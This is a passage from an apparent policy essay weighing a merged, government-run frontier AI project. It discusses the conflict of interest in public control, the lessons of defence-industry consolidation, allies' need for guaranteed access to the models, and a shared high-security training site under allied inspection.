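Public control creates its own conflict of interest, because the government would be judging the safety of a model it had paid for and wanted to use. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A merged project would also give whoever controlled the government a tool that no private company or opposition group could match. Companies also misuse their power over access, but customers and researchers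 can currently go to a rival.

Experience in the defence industry suggests that a single supplier would also serve the government poorly. Corrigan writes that mergers among military contractors left the Pentagon with less bargaining power and reliant on a few large firms, which fell behind commercial companies in many technologies. Allies have a further reason to hesitate, because in June the American government cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's best models without warning. Before paying for the project, allies would want a legal right to use its models.

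Governments could test part of the idea without merging the developers by building a shared high-security site where competing companies trained their largest models and an allied agency inspected them. This would protect the weights better and make supervision easier while keeping several independent research teams. But it would still put the most valuable files in one place, and the companies would have to trust the operator to keep their secrets from one another.
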